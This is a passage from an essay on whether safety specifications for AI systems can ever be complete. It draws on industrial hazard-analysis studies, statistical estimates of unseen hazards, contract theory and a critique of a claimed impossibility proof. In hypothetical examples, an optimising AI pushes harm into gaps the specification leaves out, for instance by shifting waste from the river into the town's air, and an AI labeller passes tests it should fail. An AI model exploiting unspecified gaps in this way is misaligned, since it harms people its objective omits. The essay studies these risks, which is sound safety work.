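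The error always goes in this direction if the teams work separately but find the same hazards hard to spot. If pᵢ is the chance that a team finds hazard i, the formula estimates roughly (Σpᵢ)² / Σpᵢ², which is never more than the true number and equals it only when all the pᵢ are the same. A hazard that neither team could find (pᵢ = 0) has no effect on the estimate. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that a related estimate, for prompts given to language models, also errs low and covers only what one particular way of sampling could still turn up.

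Caseley and colleagues mention the problem and warn that a cursory team might find only the easy hazards. But they also treat the shared standard, similar techniques and equally qualified staff as reasons for confidence in the result. These similarities make the comparison fair, but they also make the two teams more likely to overlook the same hazards, so 46.9 is probably too low. The two lists alone aren't enough to estimate by how much.

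### What accidents and start-ups reveal

Accident reports are a better check on a hazard analysis than the findings of other methods, because accidents don't depend on what a team managed to imagine. In a 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, the Finnish researcher Jouko Suokas checked HAZOP against both. According to Caseley and colleagues, HAZOP found 89% of the hazards that all the methods together had found, counting only the kinds HAZOP looks for (its coverage), and 71% of the hazards in accident reports (its validity).

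Part of the gap may exist because accidents can involve hazards outside HAZOP's defined scope. The rest suggests that analysts overlook some of the same hazards even when they use different methods. Experience didn't always help, and in one of Suokas's trials the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. Suokas attributed many omissions to the search process, which relies on rules of thumb and has no fixed procedure to guarantee that it is complete.

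In a later study, *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy (1988) collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from a data bank. For each incident, they judged which contributing factors HAZOP, FMEA and two other methods would have identified if applied to the whole plant. By their estimate, the methods would have identified 55% of the factors overall, including 66% of physical factors, 49% of human factors and 33% of management and information factors. Even 55% may be generous, because the researchers already knew what had gone wrong, which makes it easy to believe that a method would have caught it. Newer methods such as STPA, which treats accidents as failures of control, try to cover more of the management and information factors.

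*Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) followed a small Danish chemical plant from its drawings to its first runs. The plant separated methanol, which is poisonous and flammable, from another product. The team used several methods in turn and recorded what each added.

The team began with HAZOP. With the most common causes of trouble printed on their forms, they recorded 19 possible disturbances, compared with 9 in an earlier analysis of equivalent equipment without the printed causes. The printed causes may not explain the whole increase, because the team could also draw on what they had learned the first time. They then went through the operating procedure and asked what would happen if the operator did each step too early, too late, to the wrong object and so on. This led to 23 changes in the plant, even though HAZOP is in principle a complete analysis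 of disturbances. The procedures hadn't existed when the team did the HAZOP, so nobody had thought to ask about a valve left open from the previous step.

When the plant started up, the team found about twenty more hazards that nobody could have seen on a diagram. For example, some drain taps were placed where a jet of hot water would bounce off another pipe and splash the operator. The desk analyses had identified about 200 hazards, roughly 90% of the total.

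One safeguard also had a fault. An interlock stopped the flow of residue into a drum when a pointer on the scales passed 100 kilograms, but the residue still in the pipe then drained into the drum and moved the pointer to 107. If the operator pressed the button again, nothing would stop the drum from overfilling, because the pointer was already past the sensor.

A more worrying discovery was that one electrical failure could open the bottom valve of the distillation vessel and release boiling methanol. The team had noticed this problem months before but had described it ambiguously and only partly fixed it.

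The 90% figure is correct only if start-up revealed every remaining hazard. Taylor and colleagues wrote their report right after start-up and said that only several years of operation would show how safe the plant was. They had also excluded repair and maintenance from the study, and maintenance errors were among the factors that Suokas and Pyy found hardest to identify.

### A rival method with twice as many causes

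In *Results Matter*, MacGregor makes a harsher case against HAZOP. MacGregor runs a Canadian engineering firm and conducts reviews by a different method, Process Flow Failure Modes (PFFM), and so has a commercial interest in the result. In PFFM, the review leader follows the flow through the plant before the meeting, imagines each component failing or each operator making a mistake, and fills in the causes. The team then works out the consequences and adds anything missing.

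MacGregor applied PFFM to three oil and gas facilities that had already had a HAZOP, using the same drawings. The HAZOPs had listed 822 causes of trouble, and PFFM listed 1,682. At the largest facility, a unit that turns heavy oil into lighter products and coke, 95 causes appeared only in the HAZOP and 1,024 only in the PFFM review. Two of the three HAZOPs had not considered fire. The HAZOP teams also assumed they had dealt with power cuts by considering the failure of each pump separately, but a power cut can stop several pumps at once.

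These numbers are counts of causes, and a reviewer who divides causes more finely will get more of them. But the PFFM review produced 111 recommendations from causes that only it had found, so many of the extra entries were probably useful. PFFM also missed some hazards that the HAZOP team at the gas well thought of, such as hailstorms and forest fires, which weren't on the list prepared from the drawings.

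Capture-recapture gives a rough estimate of how many causes both reviews of the coking unit missed, though MacGregor doesn't do the calculation. The number missed should roughly equal the number only HAZOP found times the number only PFFM found, divided by the number both found. The overlap is 593 entries on the HAZOP list and 446 on the PFFM list, because several HAZOP entries sometimes match a single PFFM entry. That gives an estimate of between 160 and 220 missed causes, and for the reasons above the real number could well be higher.

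A verifier can sometimes find a cause of harm that a meeting of experts missed. Suppose the specification already forbids overfilling a drum, but nobody foresaw that pressing the button twice would overfill it. This is a *new route* to a harm that the specification rules out, and a verifier could find it if the world model included the residue left in the pipe. It couldn't find a *new kind of harm*, which no property in the specification covers. The industrial studies mostly don't separate the two, so a figure like 71% or 90% can't be used as the share of harms that a specification would cover.

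The figures also give little information about the size of the remaining risk. Taylor and colleagues distinguish the share of hazards an analysis finds from the share of expected loss those hazards account for, but they report only the first. A team that misses 10% of the hazards has left out little of the risk if those hazards are splashes of hot water, but may have left out most of it if one of them is an explosion.

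### Estimating the rest from experience

Once a system is running, its operators can use incidents to estimate what is still missing from their hazard list. Suppose an operator has recorded 200 incidents, and 24 kinds of incident have happened exactly once. The chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is then about 24 / 200, or 12%, according to the *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953.

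We can see why this works by picking one of the 200 incidents at random and pretending that it happened last. It would have been new to the operator only if no other incident on the record was of the same kind, which is true of 24 of the 200. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how researchers have used the same idea to study animal species and Shakespeare's vocabulary. The method doesn't require knowing how many kinds exist, and *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) proves that the estimate is accurate for a large enough sample even if the number of kinds is infinite.

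Two hundred incidents is not a large sample, though. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with 95% confidence, the error after n incidents is at most

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / n).

With 200 incidents, the error is guaranteed to be at most about 36 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 48%. The actual error will usually be much smaller because the guarantee has to hold in the worst case, but it would take about 10,300 incidents to guarantee an error of at most 5 points.

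The estimate also depends on how finely the operator sorts incidents. It will be high if every leaking valve counts as its own kind, because most kinds will then have happened only once, and low if all "human error" counts as one kind. The 12% is a share of incidents and doesn't account for severity, so the next new kind could be a blown fuse or a fire.

The estimate further assumes that conditions stay the same, and in real plants they drift. Kenny (2019), in *HAZOP Revalidation and Focus on Major Accident Hazards*, gives an example from ExxonMobil's Fawley site in England. Each time a team there repeated a HAZOP of the same unit, it found fewer serious risks, which might suggest that few were left. Then a team looked at the plant's own records and noticed that steam shortages were causing two or three unplanned shutdowns a year. Every restart brought a chance of overfilling a tall tower,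 and the existing risk assessment hadn't allowed for so many restarts. The team raised the estimated frequency tenfold, and because the unit had eight similar towers, it recorded eight new medium risks. The hazard had been on the list all along. (ExxonMobil also saves staff time if this kind of review replaces some of its full HAZOPs, and Kenny recommends that it should.)

An error rate for unlisted hazards is even harder to obtain before a system has run. The (1 − ε)ⁿ bound from the guaranteed safe AI proposal accounts only for errors in the world model. For the bound to cover all harm, ε would also have to include the daily chance of an unlisted hazard, which nobody knows.

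When incidents are small and frequent, an operator can use experience to estimate how often new kinds will appear. If the 200 incidents occurred over 1,000 days, there was one every five days on average. With a 12% chance that each is a new kind, the daily chance of a new kind is about 2.4%. The chance of going a year without one is 0.976³⁶⁵, or about 0.0001, so the operator can be almost certain of seeing a new kind within a year.

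For a disaster that has never happened, the record is much less informative. After a thousand days without one, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the daily chance is below about 0.3%. Putting that into the formula guarantees only a 33% chance of a disaster-free year. To justify an ε of one in a million, as in the river example, the operator would need about three million days without a disaster, or more than 8,000 years.

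AI developers can collect evidence faster than that, because a test may take only seconds. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) adapts the idea behind Good–Turing to AI testing and calculates an upper limit on the probability of a failure that testers haven't yet seen. Testers who keep checking an ordinary estimate and stop as soon as it looks good will tend to stop on a lucky result. The new limit stays valid whenever they stop, whereas an earlier application of the idea, also from 2026, required testers to fix the number of tests in advance. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses a related measure of how often a machine-learning system will meet conditions for which it has too few examples, including some it has seen once or twice.

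Larger samples solve the problem of the 36 points, but the tests still have to resemble real use. Users will ask for things that the testers didn't, and attackers will look for whatever the testers left out. Someone also has to recognise each failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* gives that job to a language model with written instructions. If a labelling model's instructions cover the river but not the air, it could mark a test as a success even though the AI sent all 10 units up the chimney. A million more tests like that would only lower the estimate.

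## Can a list of hazards ever be complete?

Expert teams miss hazards, but a larger team with more time might conceivably find them all. Whether a complete list is possible in principle depends on what it has to cover. Engineers can cover everything in a model of a system. A list that says only "no harm of any kind" leaves nothing out by definition, but nobody can check a machine against it as it stands. A list might also happen to cover every real-world hazard, but its writers couldn't confirm this by studying the list.

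### Filling in every cell

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) comes closer than most methods to a complete list. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, divide it into four steps:

1. Name the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to what, and what feedback comes back.
3. Go through each command, or "control action", and look for ways it could lead to a hazard.
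4. Work out what could cause each of these unsafe actions, and what could stop a correct command from taking effect.

In the third step, the analyst checks every control action against the same four possibilities. It can be unsafe to leave the action out, to take it at all, to take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. If the AI at the imaginary chemical plant has 12 control actions, the analyst has a table of 48 cells and can easily see when every cell is done.

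Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete". An action either happens or it doesn't, and if it happens, the fault must lie in the action itself, its timing or its duration.

Here are eight of the 48 cells, assuming the only listed hazard is more than 1 unit of waste entering the river in a day.

| | Open the river valve | Send waste to the furnace |
|---|---|---|
| Not done | The tank fills up and spills into the river | The tank fills up and spills into the river |
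| Done | The river has already had its 1 unit | No hazard on the list |
| Wrong time or order | The valve opens before the flow meter is on | The furnace starts after the tank has begun to spill |
| Wrong duration | The valve stays open after 1 unit has gone | The furnace stops before the tank has enough room |

Seven cells contain a way to break the river limit. The remaining cell is empty because burning 9 units of waste doesn't put any of it in the river. Leveson and Thomas allow empty cells, so the analyst can finish the table without listing the smoke.

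Leveson and Thomas recommend a short list of broadly worded hazards, usually no more than seven to ten. One of their examples is a nuclear power plant releasing dangerous materials. If the chemical plant's list included a similar hazard, the smoke would go in the empty cell. They also advise analysts to consider adding a hazard when they notice an important unsafe action that matches none on the list. This can fill a gap in the list, but only if the analyst already suspects that the smoke matters.

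A cell that has an entry can also be missing others. One of the handbook's examples is an aircraft's automatic brake controller. Braking can be unsafe because it happens during take-off, is too weak on landing, or is uneven and turns the aircraft. All three belong in the same cell, so an analyst who thought only of take-off would fill the cell and miss the other two. The four categories are complete, but the analyst still has to think of the circumstances in which each command is dangerous. A verifier does better at this because it checks every course of events that a formal world model allows.

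Neither method covers what the model omits. Leveson and Thomas note that a control structure doesn't usually show how close components are to each other or how fire would spread between them. If the waste tank stands next to the furnace, the analyst has no cell to fill in about fire spreading between them, because no command connects the two.

Where the model ends matters even more when a system makes decisions about people. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials used a system that rated families by their risk of fraud. They wrongly accused more than 26,000 families, many of whom fell deep into debt or had to sell their homes. The engineers' model ended at the risk score. Dobbe argues that it should have included the effects of a false accusation on a family's finances and health, which would have made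 the hazard obvious. This is easier to see after the scandal, but a false accusation is a familiar hazard.

Researchers have recently begun to apply STPA to the most advanced AI systems. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the AI's actual capabilities and autonomy. This covers even capabilities that nobody has thought of, but to check it, someone would have to find out what those capabilities are, which is a large part of the original problem.

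### Ruling out all harm by definition

The broadest specification is "no harm occurs", but a verifier can't use it until somebody defines which states of the world model count as harm. Leveson and Thomas address a small version of this problem when they warn analysts not to use the word "unsafe" in describing a hazard, because a hazard such as "aircraft experiences unsafe flight" is circular. They report that some analysts who wrote such hazards struggled with the rest of the analysis and missed important cases.

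Philosophers have had trouble defining harm too. Bradley called it "a Frankensteinian jumble" that should be replaced with better-behaved notions. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) quote him in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* but still offer a formal definition. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome worse for them than some default. To apply the definition, an engineer needs a model of what causes what, a number for how good each outcome is for the person (its utility), and a default utility for comparison.

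Suppose a resident of the town downwind rates clean air at 10, the smoke from 9 units of waste at 6, and the smoke from an older plant on the same site at 5. The AI harms the resident if the default is clean air, because 6 is less than 10, but not if the default is the older plant, because 6 is more than 5.

Beckers and colleagues regard this as a strength of the definition because it identifies what people disagree about. They imagine a patient who dies of brain cancer after an AI system overlooks an operable tumour. The system is more accurate than human doctors overall, but a human would probably have caught this tumour. The family compares the death with what a human diagnosis would have achieved. The hospital says the only fair comparison is with outcomes that were possible under its policy of using the system.

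Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default action instead. They measure the harm of an action by the expected value of

max(0, U* − U),

where U is the utility the person actually got and U* is what they would have got under the default action. Compared with shutting the plant down, burning 9 units harms the town. Compared with pouring all 10 units into the river, it might count as a benefit.

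A verifier can work with definitions like these once somebody has chosen the default and the utilities. But choosing the utilities still requires a list of hazards. The resident's utility of 6 has to reflect every way the smoke affects them, including their health, the smell and the value of their house. Beckers and colleagues combine all the relevant variables into a single "outcome", and somebody has to decide which variables to include. If nobody includes the smoke's effect on an unborn child, the definition of harm omits it, just as the river limit omits the air.

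### Is anything missing from the list?

If even one resident downwind gets sick from a hazard missing from the plant's list, that proves the list was incomplete. Nobody can confirm that the list is complete just by reading it, because completeness depends on everything that could happen at the plant. They would need to compare the list with a second account of the plant, and then they would have to ask whether that account was complete.

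The problem is smaller when people describe something they built, as the seL4 developers did when they listed their assumptions. An engineer can likewise list all nine colour combinations of two three-colour traffic lights and mark the one that gives both roads a green light. That list covers every colour combination, but it omits other hazards, such as a light falling on a car.

Nuclear engineers argued about completeness in the 1970s. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which tried to identify the main ways a reactor's core could melt and estimate their likelihood. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) found it "conceptually impossible" for such an analysis to be complete in a mathematical sense. They proposed the more modest goal of showing with reasonable assurance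 that the omitted accidents add little to the risk. They counted an omission as significant if it at least doubled the total risk.

The imaginary plant would fail this test badly, because after the proof its total risk is about 5,000 times the risk from breaking the river limit. A better proof makes the test harder to pass, because a smaller omission is then enough to double the remaining risk.

The reviewers couldn't apply their test by reading the study, so they also looked at operating experience. By then, reactors had run for several hundred reactor-years. In the three years since the study, nobody had found a new type of accident that would double or triple its estimate. But the operating record was too short to rule out a meltdown rate tens of times higher than the study's figure. Some reviewers had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". One, Frank von Hippel, doubted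 that the method could show with much confidence that the total risk, including unknown accidents, was well below the limit set by experience.

Six months later, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Cooling water had escaped through a stuck valve, and the operators misread what was happening. The Reactor Safety Study had already listed small coolant leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the Commission's priorities didn't adequately reflect this.

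### A claimed proof of impossibility

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, makes a stronger claim, that nobody can ever write a complete specification of harm, however much data they have and however clever their methods. The argument uses information theory. Suppose a state of the world comes up at random and someone has to say whether it is harmful. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain the true answer O is beforehand. The mutual information I(O;I) measures how much of that uncertainty disappears when they consult the specification I. Young's theorem is

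I(O;I) < H(O)

whenever the truth about harm is external to the specification. In plain words, the specification always leaves some doubt about what is harmful.

Young sketches a proof by contradiction that no specification can be perfect. The argument is that a perfect specification would determine the truth completely, but the truth is external to the specification, so it contains information that the specification lacks.

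The first step is mistaken. A phone number is external to an address book, but the address book can contain all of it. Young compares a specification to a map, which can't contain everything about the territory, but a specification of harm only has to record whether each state is harmful.

A small example refutes the theorem. A world has four equally likely states. The town council has ruled that two are harmful and two are safe, and everybody accepts its ruling. Before anyone looks up the answer, the chance of harm is one half, so H(O) = 1 bit. An engineer copies the council's four decisions into a table. Anyone who consults the table knows the answer for certain, so the remaining uncertainty is 0 and I(O;I) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The table captures all of the council's decisions, even though they are external to it. The theorem requires I(O;I) to be less than H(O), but here both equal 1 bit.

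We could try to rescue the theorem by treating the specification as a fixed text, with no answers that vary from state to state. A quantity that never varies has no mutual information with anything, so I(O;I) would be 0 and the inequality would hold, but it would hold equally for a perfect specification and a blank one. Young evidently means the answers rather than the text, because the paper proposes to estimate I(O;I) from a system's predictions.

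No experiment could refute the inequality in the test that Young says could falsify the result, I(O;I) ≤ H(O), because it holds for any two random quantities. In Young's example, people label 1,000 medical cases, the entropy is 0.8 bits, and the system captures 0.4 bits. This would show that the system is imperfect, but not that a better one couldn't capture all 0.8 bits, since the inequality allows the two sides to be equal.

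Young's later paper, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025), fixes a small problem by adding the condition H(O) > 0. Without it, if every state were safe, H(O) would be 0 and the theorem would require negative mutual information, which is impossible. But the four-state world has H(O) = 1, so the new condition doesn't exclude it. Young treats H(O) > 0 as a sign that harm is ambiguous or depends on context, but nothing is ambiguous in the four-state world, where the uncertainty comes only from not knowing which state will occur.

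The later paper also appeals to the data processing inequality, a standard theorem that processing data can't add information about its source. Young needs the processed data to contain strictly less information (<), but the theorem gives only ≤, since some processing, such as copying a file, loses none.

A different condition would repair the argument. Let X be the description of the state that the specification has to work with, and let H(O|X) be the doubt about harm that remains once we know X. If the specification's answer depends only on X, the data processing inequality gives

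I(O;I) ≤ H(O) − H(O|X).

The right-hand side is less than H(O) whenever O is still uncertain once X is known. Suppose people agree that two of the four states are harmful and one is safe, but split evenly over the fourth. H(O) is then about 0.95 bits. The disagreement over the fourth state accounts for 0.25 bits of this and remains when X is known, so even the best table captures only about 0.70 bits.

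This limits specifications of disputed harms, but people can still write safe ones. The engineer can forbid the fourth state along with the two harmful ones. The table then predicts people's opinions poorly, but it protects everyone who thinks the fourth state is harmful. The system can also do less, and sometimes every option is disputed. Young gives the example of a medical system that can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries. Whichever it chooses, some people will call the choice harmful, and refusing to choose is worse.

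A better description also removes some doubt. Young points out that chemotherapy can harm one patient and help another. That is a reason to include the patient's condition in X, but somebody has to know that it matters.

Judgements can also change after engineers have written the table. If everyone in the original four-state world decides that one of the safe states is harmful, H(O) falls to 0.81 bits and the old table captures only 0.31 bits of that. *The Specification Trap* (2025) attributes the weakness of specifications to fixing them and closing them to revision, and does not dismiss them as useless. Updating the table would restore its full score.

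Finally, an open-ended domain has too many states to list in a table. A complete specification may still be possible, because a short rule can cover endless cases, as r ≤ 1 does for the river. If there are infinitely many states, there are more ways to divide them into harmful and safe than there are finite texts, so most divisions have no finite description. But Young does not show that the division people care about lacks one.

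### Why contracts have gaps

Economists and lawyers have studied incomplete lists for decades without needing a proof that complete ones are impossible. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI's reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour, to a contract with a worker. A complete contract would cover every action in every state of the world, which real contracts almost never do. For example, a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 probably doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

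Some gaps in contracts are oversights. Others exist because an unlikely event isn't worth the time to discuss and write down, or because a court couldn't tell whether it had happened. People also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to know more later and can then renegotiate or let a judge decide. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions have gaps for similar reasons, and that designers should expect them.

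People manage with incomplete contracts because courts and social norms fill the gaps. Suppose an employer pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and a vase later appears in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker will walk around the vase, knowing that breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling guilty. A robot with a reward for moving boxes and no penalty for breakages has no reason to avoid the vase. Adding the rule "never break a vase" wouldn't fully fix this, because breaking one might be justified if the boxes held medical equipment that injured people needed at once.

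If a contract doesn't mention the vase, a judge can still decide who should pay after it breaks, but a verifier checks a safety specification before the system runs and uses only what the engineers have written. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider loading all of a community's norms into an AI as impossible as writing a complete contract. They would rather build AI that can consult outside norms when something unexpected comes up, as the worker does. A safety proof for such an AI would have to show that it consults those norms correctly.

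Contract theory also gives a reason to be careful with the parts people can specify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom on jobs that combine easily measured tasks with ones that are hard to measure. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. Similarly, a tighter limit on waste in the river could lead to more waste going up the chimney.

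The argument from contracts rests on practical limits, and AI may weaken part of it. If AI can draft and check clauses easily, the effort of writing them down becomes a weak reason to leave them out. AI drafting helps less with events that nobody foresees, or with terms that nobody can state clearly enough for a court or a verifier.

### Systems without a full specification

Software companies often can't say what their own systems should do. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, a companion to a 2025 talk by Mike Dodds, argues that good formal specifications exist for only a few kinds of software, such as compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels. Verifying these is expensive but possible. Nobody has a precise account of what a web browser or a word processor should do, and Dodds thinks nobody could write a coherent one for most systems. Much of the real software that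 people have proved correct is therefore among the easiest to specify.

Most systems have too many partial specifications, and these conflict. When Dodds asks clients for a specification, they may produce two slides or a 7,000-page document. If Galois finds that the system doesn't match it, the client may reply that it doesn't matter or that the company changed it six months ago. When Galois and the client try to write a formal specification together, they run into questions about unusual cases that the client has never considered.

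Even PDF is hard to specify, though it should be one of the easier cases because it has a published standard and billions of people can open the files. Users tend to blame the software when a file won't open, so every PDF reader tries to repair files that break the standard, and each does it slightly differently. Galois spent several years on a formal specification and couldn't classify most of the files in a large collection as good or bad. The finished specification neither matched what real PDF readers do nor settled what they should do. In 2025, a seminar on specifications at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, also described producing good ones as a longstanding problem.

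Dodds expects AI to make proofs easy to produce. Engineers could then quickly verify every compiler and microkernel. But "even Claude can't tell us what to want," so they would get stuck on everything else.

A safety specification doesn't have to describe everything a system does. The Rust language's borrow checker guarantees that a program written in the language's safe subset won't make memory errors, whatever else the program does. Similarly, we can require a web browser never to send one site's passwords to another, even if we haven't specified the rest of its behavior. These partial specifications are useful, but someone still has to think of each one.

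## Why do open-ended tasks bring hazards that nobody listed?

An *open-ended task* is one whose possible actions and effects nobody has fixed in advance, such as "keep this plant profitable" or "organise my trip". Such tasks create more new routes to harms that the specification forbids, and more new kinds of harm that it doesn't mention. A proof can cover any number of new routes if its world model includes them.

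### One proof for ten trillion routes

Suppose the AI at the chemical plant has 20 tools, including ones that open the river valve, start the furnace, order supplies and send email. If it uses ten in a row and may repeat them, there are 20¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³. A tester who tried one sequence a second would need about 325,000 years to try them all.

A verifier can avoid this by proving an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and that no step can make false. For the plant, the invariant could be "the river has received at most 1 unit of waste today". It is true at midnight, when the day's total is zero. The verifier then shows for each tool that if the statement is true before the AI uses the tool, it is still true afterwards. For most tools this is trivial. Sending an email, for example, puts nothing in the river. The valve passes only if its controller adds up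 the day's releases and blocks any that would take the total above 1 unit.

After 20 checks, the limit holds for every sequence of ten or a thousand steps. A twenty-first tool would raise the number of ten-step sequences by 63%, but the verifier would need only one more check.

If the AI can write its own programs, no list of tools is complete. Engineers can still prove that the limit holds if every command to the valve goes through the same controller, because they then need only show that the controller refuses excessive releases, whatever program sends the command. The limit could still be exceeded if the AI hired a tanker to empty waste into the river. In that case the world model would be false, and the gauge in the river would reveal the error.

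None of these checks covers air pollution or false advertising, so the verifier passes every sequence in which the AI does nothing but burn waste or email customers false claims about the product. A verifier can check all the sequences by itself, but someone has to specify which harms it checks for, even though there are surely far fewer kinds of harm than sequences of actions.

### Where new kinds of harm come from

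The most obvious source of unlisted hazards is a wider range of actions. When the plant's AI could operate only valves and a furnace, its engineers had to think about spills, fires and fumes. With email it can also libel a competitor or leak a customer's details, and with a bank account it can cheat a supplier. Each new tool affects new people, and engineers trained to handle waste may know very little about what could hurt a supplier.

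Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe many automated systems as working in an "open context", surroundings that engineers can't specify fully enough to define the right behaviour for every set of conditions. Even a car's automatic emergency brake, which has only one job, works in an open context. They call the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they specify a "semantic gap". These gaps arise partly because people hand over decisions that used to depend on human intuition or ethical judgement. The plant's owners probably never gave its human manager a written rule against lying to the town's doctors about the smoke, so they may not think to give the AI one.

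Steps that are each acceptable can also cause harm in combination. Suppose an AI assistant organising a family's holiday posts their travel dates on a public page for friends and gives their address in a public advertisement for a cat-sitter. Either post might be fine alone, but a burglar who reads both knows which house is empty and when. Someone who approves 20 tools one at a time has not considered the 190 pairs or the 1,140 groups of three. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) warn of effects that are "individually plausible yet collectively catastrophic" in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of attempts to verify the plans of AI agents.

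Some dangerous combinations are new routes to a harm that the specification already forbids. If the family's specification forbids telling strangers that the house is empty, a verifier with a good enough world model could find the two posts that together reveal it. But if nobody thought of burglary when writing the specification, the verifier could check every combination and find nothing wrong.

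An AI can also change its surroundings until its original specification is no longer adequate. Rueß and Burton note that the conditions a system works in can shift over time and bring situations its designers didn't consider. An AI can cause such a shift by doing its job well. Suppose the river limit makes the water clean, so a developer builds 200 homes on the bank, downwind of the chimney. The limit still holds, but the smoke now reaches far more people.

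Other automated systems are part of the surroundings too. Rueß and Burton give the example of self-driving cars from different manufacturers, which can interact in heavy traffic in ways that no single manufacturer controls. If five plants on the river have similar AIs, and all five burn their waste on the nights when fuel is cheapest, the town gets five plants' smoke at once, but an engineer studying any one plant would see only a fifth of it.

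### How optimisation pushes harm into the gaps

An AI that *optimises* searches for the actions that score best on some objective. It can regularly cause an unlisted harm that might otherwise happen only occasionally, by accident, because sacrificing things the objective doesn't mention doesn't lower its score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when this happens in a simple mathematical model. A person cares about L features of the world, s₁ to s_L, and their utility U(s) rises whenever any feature rises. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C also rises with every feature. Each feature i can't fall below a floor bᵢ. A robot receives an objective that includes only J of the L features, and it changes the world step by step until that objective is as high as possible.

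Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every feature left out of its objective is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a feature in the objective and get a better score, so it would not have finished. This isn't always bad for the person, since some of these lowest values are tolerable.

The second theorem gives conditions under which the person can end up arbitrarily badly off:

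- For every utility level u, the set of states that are possible and have U(s) ≥ u is *compact* (closed and bounded). Loosely, if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, it reaches a state that is either impossible or worse than u.
- At least one unmentioned feature has a floor low enough to allow serious damage.

If both conditions hold, any incomplete objective of this type eventually takes the person's utility below u, whatever search method the robot uses. Given some technical assumptions, diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the first condition. As the robot increases a feature that the objective mentions, each further increase gives the person less value for the resources it takes. Eventually the increases are no longer worth those resources to the person, but the robot keeps making them.

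Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that ranks posts. Its designer cares about four features, including advertising income and the users' well-being. Utility is the sum of the four features, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best ranking scores 5 on each feature, for a total of 20. A robot whose objective includes only two of the features will raise those two to about 7.1 each and reduce the others to 0, for a total of 14.1. If the ranking started at 2 for each included feature and about 6.8 for each of the others, utility could first rise from 17.6 to 20 and then fall to 14.1.

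The loss in this example is limited because pushing a feature below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. Loss can be unlimited only if something can keep getting worse and frees more resources as it does.

The outcome is also better if the person can correct the objective along the way. Suppose the robot wastes nothing, and the person keeps updating the objective so that it mentions the features that currently matter most to them relative to the resources used. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each update then makes the person better off, up to a point, provided the robot changes the world only a little between updates. A specification that engineers finalise before launch gets no such corrections. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that discuss limiting how strongly a system optimises.

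### What a proved limit does to the chimney

The robot in this model pursues an incomplete objective, whereas a proved limit only rules out actions. Once the AI at the plant releases no more than 1 unit into the river, the limit gives it no reason to release even less. Any incentive to pollute the air has to come from the AI's own objective, such as keeping disposal cheap.

Suppose each outlet gets more expensive the more the AI uses it, so that sending r units to the river and a units into the air costs r² + a². The plant must dispose of 10 units a day, so r + a = 10. With no limit, the cheapest choice is to send 5 units to the river and 5 into the air, at a cost of 50. With a proved limit of r ≤ 1, the cheapest choice is to send 1 unit to the river and 9 into the air, at a cost of 82. The proof is valid, but the plant now sends 80% more smoke into the town's air.

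Whether people are better off depends on how quickly the danger grows with the amount of waste. Suppose with the even split, the river waste has a 1 in 100 chance of making someone seriously ill in a year and the smoke has a 1 in 200 chance.

| | Risk from river | Risk from smoke | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Limit, if risk is proportional to waste | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.011 |
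| Limit, if risk grows with the square of waste | 0.0004 | 0.0162 | 0.0166 |

(The totals ignore the tiny chance of illness from both.) In the second row, the limit cuts the risk from the river by 80% but total risk by only about a quarter, though it is still worth having. In the third row, the limit cuts the risk from the river by 96% but makes the plant more dangerous overall.

The calculation assumes that the AI can substitute one outlet for the other. If the plant had no chimney and the only alternative to the river were a safe but expensive treatment unit, the same limit would reduce pollution rather than move it. A proven limit is therefore least likely to shift harm elsewhere when the system has few other ways to do its job, but an AI with an open-ended task usually has many.

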